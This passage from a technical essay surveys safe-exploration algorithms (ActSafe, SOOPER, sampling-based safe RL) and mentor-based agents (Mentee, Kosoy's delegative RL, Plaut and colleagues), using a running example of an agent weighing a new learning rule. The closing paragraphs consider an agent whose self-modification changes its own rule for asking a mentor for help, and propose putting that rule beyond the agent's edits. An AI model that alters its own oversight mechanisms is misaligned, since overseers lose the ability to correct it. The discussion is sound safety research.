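This method restricts the agent according to the worst model it still keeps, so how probable that model is matters little. Suppose the agent in the running example keeps every hypothesis with a weight above 5%, and ruin has a cost of 1. With d = 0.05, it may not simply switch to the new learning rule at either w = 0.9 or w = 0.1. A moderate doubt therefore has the same effect as near certainty, and staying with the old rule does nothing to reduce that doubt.

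### Recent algorithms and their results

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to robots with continuous movements. Its algorithm begins with a set of safe policies. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and runs whichever allowed policy should visit the states where its model is most uncertain. As the model improves, worst-case costs fall and more policies become available. After these episodes, the algorithm looks for the allowed policy with the highest reward.

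The first stage exists because an agent that only seeks reward may never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe. With this stage, ActSafe provably keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability, and after finitely many episodes it comes close to the best reward available within the set of policies it can reach by repeated certification. It does not test better policies outside that set. The proof assumes known limits on how quickly the robot's dynamics and costs can change, which play the same role as L in the example above.

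With a Gaussian process as its model, ActSafe learned to swing up a simulated pendulum without incurring any penalties for unsafe behavior. Two less cautious versions earned more reward but broke the safety limit. As and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with only camera images as input. It incurred much lower penalties than its rivals but earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, it broke the limit only once.

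However, the agents in the camera tests first collected data for 200,000 steps, or 200 full episodes, without any safety requirement. The results therefore show that an agent can be fairly safe after a period of unsafe practice. As and colleagues suggest that this practice could be supervised.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two stages with one. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is safe under every model the designer considers plausible. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. The agent takes the action if the total is below d; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. Leaving discounting aside, if the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 10, the agent could take an action with an estimated further cost of 12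 but not one with 16.

SOOPER also trains in its learned model, where an episode ends when the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned, so it learns to avoid these interventions when it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertainty leads it to explore and expand the range of policies it can safely use.

The table compares the main tests of the two algorithms.

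| Test | What the agent had at the start | Safety during learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, pendulum | Reward and cost functions | No cost | Lower than without caution |
| ActSafe, Safety Gym from images | 200,000 steps of unrestricted data | Much lower costs than its rivals | Slightly below LAMBDA |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | Policies trained with altered dynamics | Within the limit in all five | At least equal to every rival that stayed within the limit |
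| SOOPER, real remote-controlled race car | A policy trained in a simulator | Within the limit throughout | About twice that of the starting policy |

Single episodes could exceed the safety limit without counting as a violation, because the tests measured average cost. In ActSafe's Safety Gym tests, the limit was a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, and As and colleagues estimated the average from 50 episodes at a time. For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues generally averaged over 128 trajectories. The race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions per second, and it stayed within its limit in five repetitions. This is the strongest of these results because it comes from a physical machine, but someone can put a toy car back at the start, so its situation is very different from that of an agent that can ruin itself permanently.

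In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods are often too conservative. Their algorithm randomly draws several possible models and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. To be confident that the policy is safe, the algorithm has to draw at least one model close to the truth. If each draw has a 0.001 chance of being close enough, it needs 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of getting at least one. The researchers report that far fewer draws were enough in practice, and that the algorithm explored safely in simulation and on a real robot.

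They also write that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Their proof requires a model with a known limit on its error, and a policy that is safe for every system within that limit. If the designer sets the limit too high, there may be no such policy, and the agent can't start. If the limit is too low, the true system may lie outside it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

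### Which pessimistic beliefs these methods can correct

All these methods can correct a pessimistic belief if safe behaviour produces evidence about it. The rover sees the next square, SafeMDP infers a state's safety from its neighbours, and a learned model predicts an untried movement from similar ones. ActSafe and SOOPER also explore just to reduce their uncertainty, so they can try an option without expecting a high reward from it. Caution can also speed up learning. In a task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough in a million steps because it searched a smaller area, while an unrestricted explorer needed more.

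SOOPER's guarantee is stronger than ActSafe's. Wendl and colleagues prove that its average loss per episode, compared with the best policy that stays within the cost limit, goes to 0. This may be partly because they assume that the cautious starting policy chooses its actions with some randomness over the whole available range, so it occasionally tries every kind of action. A designer who assumes that this policy is safe has already assumed that the agent can try these actions safely. The theorem covers only expected costs and agents that restart after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave agents that never restart to future work.

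These methods don't correct a dogmatic prior. If the agent believes that only its usual policy is safe, the data it can safely collect won't weaken its belief that other policies lead to ruin, so under the worst-case rule it never tests them. A false belief that a change is irreversible persists for the same reason, unless the agent can learn that the change is reversible before making it.

The best prospect for adopting a new learning rule is to switch gradually. Suppose the old and new rules correspond to the two neighbouring states on the line, with a starting margin of 1 and an assumed bound of 2. A direct switch fails the test. But if the agent can change its learning rate or some other setting a quarter of the way at a time, it can measure the result after each change and go back if necessary. It can then reach the new rule as long as the margin stays at 0.5 or more at each stage before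 the last. For this to work, the intermediate versions must function, their effects must show up quickly, and a worse rule must not impair the agent's ability to notice the problem. If the new rule only works as a whole, the agent has no safe intermediate version to test, so the evidence has to come from someone who already knows what the rule does.

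## Letting a mentor supply the missing experience

A mentor is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose or demonstrate an action. When a mentor switches to the new learning rule, the agent sees the results even if it expected no benefit from switching. The mentor's choice can also be evidence, because a mentor who knew the rule was ruinous would not adopt it.

### When a pessimist asks for help

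An agent that asks only when it expects to gain may never ask. In the permanent version of the running example, suppose that the agent with w = 0.9 can hand one decision to a mentor. It believes that the mentor would switch half the time, whatever the new rule is like. By its own estimates, asking is worth

0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.29,

which is less than the 0.5 it gets from the old rule, so it doesn't ask. But if it believes that the mentor knows the new rule and will switch only if the rule is good, asking is worth

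0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53,

and the agent asks without any outside pressure.

An agent's trust in its mentor can therefore overcome its pessimism about the world. But that trust also comes from the prior, and a prior that is wrong about the new rule may be wrong about the mentor too. A more robust design makes the agent ask for help because it is uncertain, so that a low estimate of the avoided action's value can't prevent the request.

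### Mentee asks when it expects to learn

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent of this kind, called Mentee. It has one prior over computable environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. It treats the two as independent, so it learns about the environment from the results of the mentor's actions, but not from the mentor's choice of actions.

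At each step, Mentee either follows the Bayesian policy or defers to the mentor, with a probability that it calculates much as Inq does. Where Inq considers its most informative expedition of each length m, Mentee considers m steps under the mentor, and it counts what it could expect to learn about both the environment and the mentor. Each such period adds

1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × expected information gain}

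to the probability of deferring, where η is a constant.

Suppose the pessimist in the running example uses this rule with η = 1 and thinks the mentor is equally likely to switch as soon as it is asked or to keep the old rule forever. A single deferral would reveal which, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693. Half the time it would also reveal whether the new rule is ruinous, a further gain of 0.325. The total expected gain is 0.856, so the one-step period alone makes the agent defer with probability 0.43. If the mentor switches, the reward of 0.8 lowers w to 0. If the mentor keeps the old rule, the agent concludes that the mentor always will, soon stops asking, and stays at w = 0.9.

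The mentor only needs to switch occasionally. If the agent knows that the mentor switches with probability 0.05 each time it is asked, the expected gain from one deferral is only 0.016. But this gain doesn't shrink until the mentor switches, so the agent keeps asking, and the mentor switches after at most about 2,500 steps on average.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Mentee's probability of deferring goes to 0 and that, in the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's. They assume that the horizon is bounded, that both priors have finite entropy, and that Mentee gives the mentor's true policy some weight. The proof follows the one for Inq. Mentee's probability of deferring fades only once it has little left to learn from the mentor, so it comes to predict accurately the results of both the mentor's policy and its own. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would predict this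 and change its behaviour.

The guarantee does not make Mentee safe, because only its exploration goes through the mentor. If w were 0.3 and the new rule were ruinous, Mentee would choose to switch the first time it didn't defer. The guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the same situation, and after the switch the mentor could also get only 0.

The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% (± 2.5 percentage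 points) of its steps. Deferring sometimes reduced its reward, because the mentor led it away from a dispenser and its planner was slow to find the way back.

This mentor was weak at finding rewards but knew everything about the danger. The agents also did not start out strongly pessimistic, because their prior made each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The experiment is good evidence that a mentor can keep exploration out of traps, but it did not test whether a mentor can correct a very pessimistic prior.

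### A mentor who is safe and occasionally right

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of problems. The agent starts with a list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each describes a finite MDP and how the mentor behaves in it, so the mentor's choices are evidence about the environment. The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

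1. It never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run. This rules out entering traps.
2. It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some ε.

Kosoy calls such a mentor ε-sane, but it can be a very poor guide to reward. In a bandit with ten levers, no lever is a trap, so a mentor who picks levers at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always deferred to this mentor would never do better than random play, so the agent has to learn when to stop asking.

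Its algorithm is a cautious form of posterior sampling:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior, and plan to follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the present state. If so, the action counts as safe and the agent takes it. If not, the agent defers.
3. Update the weights on what the mentor did and what happened next.
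4. Remove any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

In the running example, a sane mentor never switches if the new rule is ruinous. We assume it switches with probability 0.1 each time if the rule is good. (Nine versions of the pessimistic hypothesis and one hopeful hypothesis, all equally weighted, give w = 0.9.) When the agent draws the hopeful hypothesis, it wants to switch, but it defers to the mentor because the pessimistic hypotheses assign zero probability to the mentor switching. If the mentor does switch, the agent can rule out the pessimistic hypotheses before any reward arrives.

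If the mentor instead keeps the old rule, the agent becomes slightly more pessimistic. With η = 0.01, it removes the hopeful hypothesis after 23 such answers and stops asking. If the new rule is good, there is a 9% chance that the mentor answers this way 23 times in a row, and the agent then keeps its false belief permanently. A lower threshold would reduce this risk but require more requests. An agent with a stronger bias would also need a lower threshold. Under the dogmatic prior, for example, the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/101, so a threshold of 0.01 would remove it after the first step.

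The agent makes a limited number of requests because it learns from them. It defers when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so each request provides expected information at least proportional to ηε. The agent starts with only ln N to learn, so the expected number of requests is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

Kosoy proves that, for a discount factor γ close enough to 1 and with η and the interval length chosen to suit it, the regret (on a scale from 0 to 1) is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4). With high probability, the number of requests is at most of the order of 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). Moving from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999999 makes the agent's horizon 10,000 times longer, while the regret bound falls to a tenth and the bound on requests grows only tenfold.

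This regret compares the agent with the best possible policy from the start, so permanent mistakes count in full. The mentor may be much worse than that policy. But the bound grows roughly as N^1.5. With 100 times as many hypotheses, it is about 1,000 times larger, and 1 − γ would have to be 10¹² times smaller to compensate. The result is far from covering an agent that considers every computable environment.

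### Learning from similar situations

An agent in a finite MDP returns to the same states, but an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many. Their agent has no prior over environments and doesn't use its rewards, learning only from what the mentor does when asked. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus its own, when both start in the same state and are never reset.

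The agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. If the agent copies an action the mentor took in a different state, the result may differ from what the mentor would have achieved in the agent's state by at most L times the distance between the two states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually also suit a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for descriptions that record only size, and the two cases would need descriptions that place them further apart.

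SafeMDP made a similar assumption about safety scores, and a bound that was too high could stop it from exploring at all. Here the agent doesn't need to know L. It only has to measure how far the current state is from earlier ones, and when a state is too unfamiliar, it asks for help instead of avoiding it.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which extends a guarantee for an easier problem to a harder one:

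1. Begin with a program that predicts the mentor's actions and learns the correct answer every time. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too varied, the number of wrong predictions grows only with the logarithm of T. Now reveal the answer on a random fraction k/T of the steps. This raises the bound on wrong predictions by a factor of about T/k.
2. Let the agent take the predicted action only if the mentor has shown that same action in a state within distance r. Otherwise it asks, and does what the mentor does. A wrong prediction can then add at most L × r to the risk of an irreparable error.
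3. An irreparable error can cost at most the reward of all T steps. The regret is therefore at most about T times the total added risk. This step doesn't change the algorithm.

Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r to T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out L, logarithms and other constants, the regret is then at most

T × r × T/k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

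The bound on the number of requests has the same exponent. Since the exponent is below 1, the average regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks both go to 0 as T grows.

The exponent is 3/4 for n = 1 and 21/22 for n = 10. Over a million steps, the agent would make about 32,000 requests in one dimension and 534,000 in ten, which is more than half of its steps. The figures for regret are the same. By the same formula, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to a tenth after 10,000 steps in one dimension, but only after 10²² steps in ten.

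The difference comes from the number of places where the agent needs an answer. Spacing answers a tenth of a unit apart takes 10 answers on a line of length 1 and 10¹⁰ in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. So in ten dimensions the agent has to ask more often and rely on less similar cases. For a million steps, r rises from 0.001 in one dimension to 0.28 in ten.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Part of it requires a lot of computation, and the agent has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is a major open problem in machine learning. They suggest that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of requests.

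### How the three guarantees differ

| | Mentee | Kosoy's agent | Agent of Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | All computable ones | A finite list of finite MDPs | MDPs with infinitely many states and local generalisation |
| Assumption about the mentor | Its policy has positive prior weight | Avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Its policy belongs to a known, limited class |
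| Reference policy | The mentor, from the agent's current situation | The best policy, from the start | The mentor, from the start |
| Guaranteed performance | At least the mentor's value in the limit | Regret, scaled between 0 and 1, goes to 0 as γ approaches 1 | Average regret per step goes to 0 as T grows |
| Requests for help | Their probability goes to 0 | Grow much more slowly than the horizon | Grow more slowly than T |

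Whether the guarantee covers a bad prior depends on the reference policy. Suppose the new rule is good but the mentor always keeps the old one. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to keep it too. It forgoes 0.3 per step but has no regret, because the mentor forgoes the same amount. Mentee also satisfies its theorem. Only Kosoy's guarantee would count the 0.3 as a loss, but it doesn't apply here because it requires a sane mentor, who would have to switch at least occasionally.

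Both Mentee and Kosoy's agent can still outperform their mentors. Once a mentor has shown that the new rule gives 0.8, either agent can keep using it, even if the mentor would have preferred something worse. Plaut and colleagues' agent can't do this because it has no information about rewards.

### What the mentor has to know

A mentor can correct a self-reinforcing bad prior only if the agent asks the mentor despite its pessimism, and the mentor is willing to try the action the agent avoids when that action is safe. A designer who doesn't know whether the new rule is good may be unable to check this willingness, because a mentor who wisely avoids a ruinous rule looks the same as one who has never considered a good rule.

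A careless mentor brings back the danger of required exploration, so a useful mentor must be able to tell good rules from bad. Suppose nine out of ten new rules really are ruinous, and the mentor adopts a good rule with probability a and a bad one with probability b. Compared with keeping the old rule, following the mentor gains 0.1 × 0.3 × a per step on average and loses 0.9 × 0.5 × b. Following the mentor is better on average only if a is more than 15 times b, so a mentor who adopts 90% of good rules must adopt fewer than 6% of bad ones.

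Small error rates also add up. If the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a fatal mistake on each request, the chance of at least one such mistake is 27% after 32,000 requests and over 99% after 534,000. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier essay on Kosoy's approach, allows the mentor to make some mistakes, but requires it to become more reliable as the agent's planning horizon grows. As one reader explained, the number of requests can grow with the ⅔ power of the horizon, so the mentor's reliability has to grow faster than that. A horizon 1,000 times longer requires a mentor more than 100 times as reliable.

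According to the essay, the mentor must know something about the environment that the agent doesn't, because otherwise nothing would protect the agent from the heaven-or-hell problem. The essay calls it unrealistic to expect a person to know the true environment, so it considers mentors who have only beliefs about it. If the agent is right about how far it can trust those beliefs, it ends up acting as well as possible according to them.

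An agent that learns from a mentor takes on the mentor's judgement, including its errors. In the running example, a mentor with w = 0.3 would teach an agent with w = 0.9 to switch to the new rule, while a mentor with w = 0.4 would teach it to keep the old one. If the new rule is good, the second mentor replaces the agent's severe pessimism with a milder pessimism that still keeps it on the old rule.

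Changes to a learning rule are especially hard for a mentor to judge. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think a mentor who can recognise dangerous actions should veto them, since this interferes less with a successful agent. In complex environments, however, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it. It is then safer for the mentor to choose the actions than to approve the agent's proposals. But a mentor who avoids unfamiliar learning rules will avoid good ones too, so the agent will stay pessimistic. If the agent asks for approval instead, the mentor may approve a ruinous rule.

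The agent's own work can also create situations that a mentor doesn't know how to handle. Someone who makes sensible decisions alone may not know what to do next in a nuclear reactor that the agent has half built. One suggested remedy is a shared diary in which mentor and agent record their reasoning. A sensible mentor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, and an agent that learned from this mentor would write such explanations too. For a new learning rule, the agent would have to explain how the rule will treat future evidence, which the agent itself may not know.

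The theorems also assume that the agent's algorithm stays the same, including its rule for when to ask for help. A real change of learning rule could alter the rule for asking, so that the agent no longer notices when it needs help. A designer could prevent this by putting the rule for asking in a separate program that the agent can't edit, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine runs its tests outside the program under test. If the mentor could also restore the old learning rule, a bad switch would no longer be permanent.
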